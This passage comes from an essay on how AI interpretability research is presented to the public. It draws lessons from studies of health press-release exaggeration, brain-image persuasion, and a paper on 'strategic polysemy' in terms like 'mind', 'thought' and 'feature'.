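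None of these three experiments showed participants a steered model, a labelled feature or an attribution graph. Their results make it plausible that such a demonstration would raise trust more than comprehension, but it could also lower trust. Golden Gate Claude was obviously malfunctioning, and some people who saw it may have come away trusting chatbots less.

In a 2025 marketing study, Stephanie Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, and they warned companies that efforts to demystify AI "may inadvertently reduce its appeal". If so, an accurate demonstration might be worse for sales than a mystifying one.

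### Lessons from health news

Research on health news offers evidence about where exaggeration begins. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues published a study of 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper it described and with the 668 news stories that resulted. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers that went further than the paper's, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals.

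| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, if the press release did | News stories that contained it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but much of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. The study was observational, so it does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and reporters to exaggerate. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases attracted more coverage, which suggests that universities could have been more careful without losing much coverage.

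The main lesson probably carries over to AI, because busy reporters depend on a company's summary in much the same way. Coverage of Anthropic's May 2024 research fits this pattern, though the evidence is only two articles about one paper. The TIME and *New York Times* articles both omitted the two limits that the company had left out of its summary.

Sumner and colleagues' figures for health press releases do not apply to interpretability research. They could treat a peer-reviewed paper as the standard and measure how far the press release departed from it. AI companies often publish their interpretability research without peer review, so the paper may itself overclaim, and a study that used it as the standard would miss this. Health reporters also receive press releases from many competing universities, while only Anthropic can study Claude's activations, so a reporter covering that research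 has fewer independent researchers who can check it.

### Lessons from brain images

Interpretability researchers often publish striking pictures, such as maps of features and diagrams of circuits. Psychologists once had good reason to worry that pictures like these make an argument seem sounder. In 2008 David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in short neuroscience articles more highly when the text came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart or no picture. One of the articles argued that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics use the same part of the brain.

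In 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues reported ten attempts to replicate the effect of brain images on whether people believe an article's claim. Across nearly 2,000 participants in total, they found that an image had little or no influence.

The evidence that words about the brain influence people's judgment is stronger. Also in 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an irrelevant sentence about brain scans. The sentence made bad explanations seem more satisfying to people without training and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Michael and colleagues found a similar effect when they repeated this kind of experiment.

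These results suggest that critics should worry less about the diagrams in a public post and more about the text around them, especially comparisons with MRI scans and living brains. The studies are an imperfect guide because participants judged a short argument about psychology, not how well anyone understands a machine. Interactive demos also differ from pictures, because a visitor who makes a chatbot keep bringing up a bridge has seen a real effect. The failed replications did not test how persuasive that is.

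### Words with two meanings

The most systematic argument about such wording is in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026), a philosophy paper that a conference on fairness in computing accepted in April. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings. It is usually harmless, but LaCroix and colleagues argue that AI researchers and companies benefit from words that have a narrow technical meaning and a much richer everyday one. For example, the public is impressed to hear that a model "reasons", but if a critic objects, the researchers can reply that they only meant it writes out intermediate steps.

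LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslighting", though it doesn't require any intention to deceive. They hold researchers responsible for using such a word if it is foreseeable that outsiders will misread it, and they do not think scare quotes or a footnote are enough to excuse it. They accept that metaphors can help scientists. For instance, computer scientists borrowed the idea of reward from psychology, and their algorithms later helped to explain how dopamine neurons work. But LaCroix and colleagues argue that such metaphors were safer when mostly specialists used them.

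The paper contains no experiment, so its claim that these words drive hype rests on examples and an argument about incentives. Companies, journalists and investors all gain from exciting language. Universities and health reporters arguably do too, yet Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggeration won more coverage. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving two groups versions of an article that differ only in whether they say "thoughts" or "intermediate steps", then asking both groups what the model can do.

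LaCroix and colleagues also list plain substitutes. An "agent" becomes a "model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools, and a task-selection policy", and "attention" becomes "weighted similarity operations". These are more precise, but few newspaper readers would understand them.

Some of the substitutes are also doubtful descriptions. The list defines "hallucination" as "output divergence from training distribution", although the paper explains that a made-up citation is a statistically likely sequence given the training data. "Made-up answer" would be clearer and more accurate. According to the entry for "introspection", a model does not access its internal states and only produces text that resembles a description of them. Jack Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts are evidence against this, at least in a narrow sense, so the supposedly neutral definition assumes an answer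 to a disputed question.

The list has no entry for "mind", "thought" or "feature", three words that interpretability researchers often use in public. The same approach might give:

| Word | What researchers usually mean | What a lay reader might think | A plainer phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind | The model's internal workings | Somebody who has experiences | "internal workings" |
| Thought | A step the model represents but does not write down | A conscious experience, like inner speech | "unwritten step" |
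| Feature | A pattern of activations associated with a concept | Something the company built into the product | "pattern of activity" |

"Mind" is the hardest term to defend. Anthropic used it in the title of its 2024 summary, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, where it mainly makes the title more exciting. Readers can't use it to predict anything about Claude that they couldn't predict from "internal workings."

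There is a better case for using the word "thought". In the experiment on the web-spinning animal, it is natural to say that Claude thought of a spider. Readers who take this to mean that "spider" was a step towards the answer will correctly predict that swapping in an ant changes the answer. The word "desperate" was similarly useful for prediction in the emotion study. "Thought" becomes misleading when readers also infer that Claude experienced the thought, which the experiment did not test. A writer can explain this distinction in an article but not in a headline.

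"Feature" can mislead in a different way from terms that make the model sound human. A reader who sees "deception feature" might take it for a product feature and suppose that Anthropic designed Claude to deceive people. This risk seems real, since a third of respondents to the Searchlight poll thought that programmers write the rules AI follows. In older machine learning research, a feature is an input, such as the size of an apartment. Specialists would struggle to give up the word because so much of their literature depends on it, but they could easily write "a pattern that is active in text about deception" for the public.
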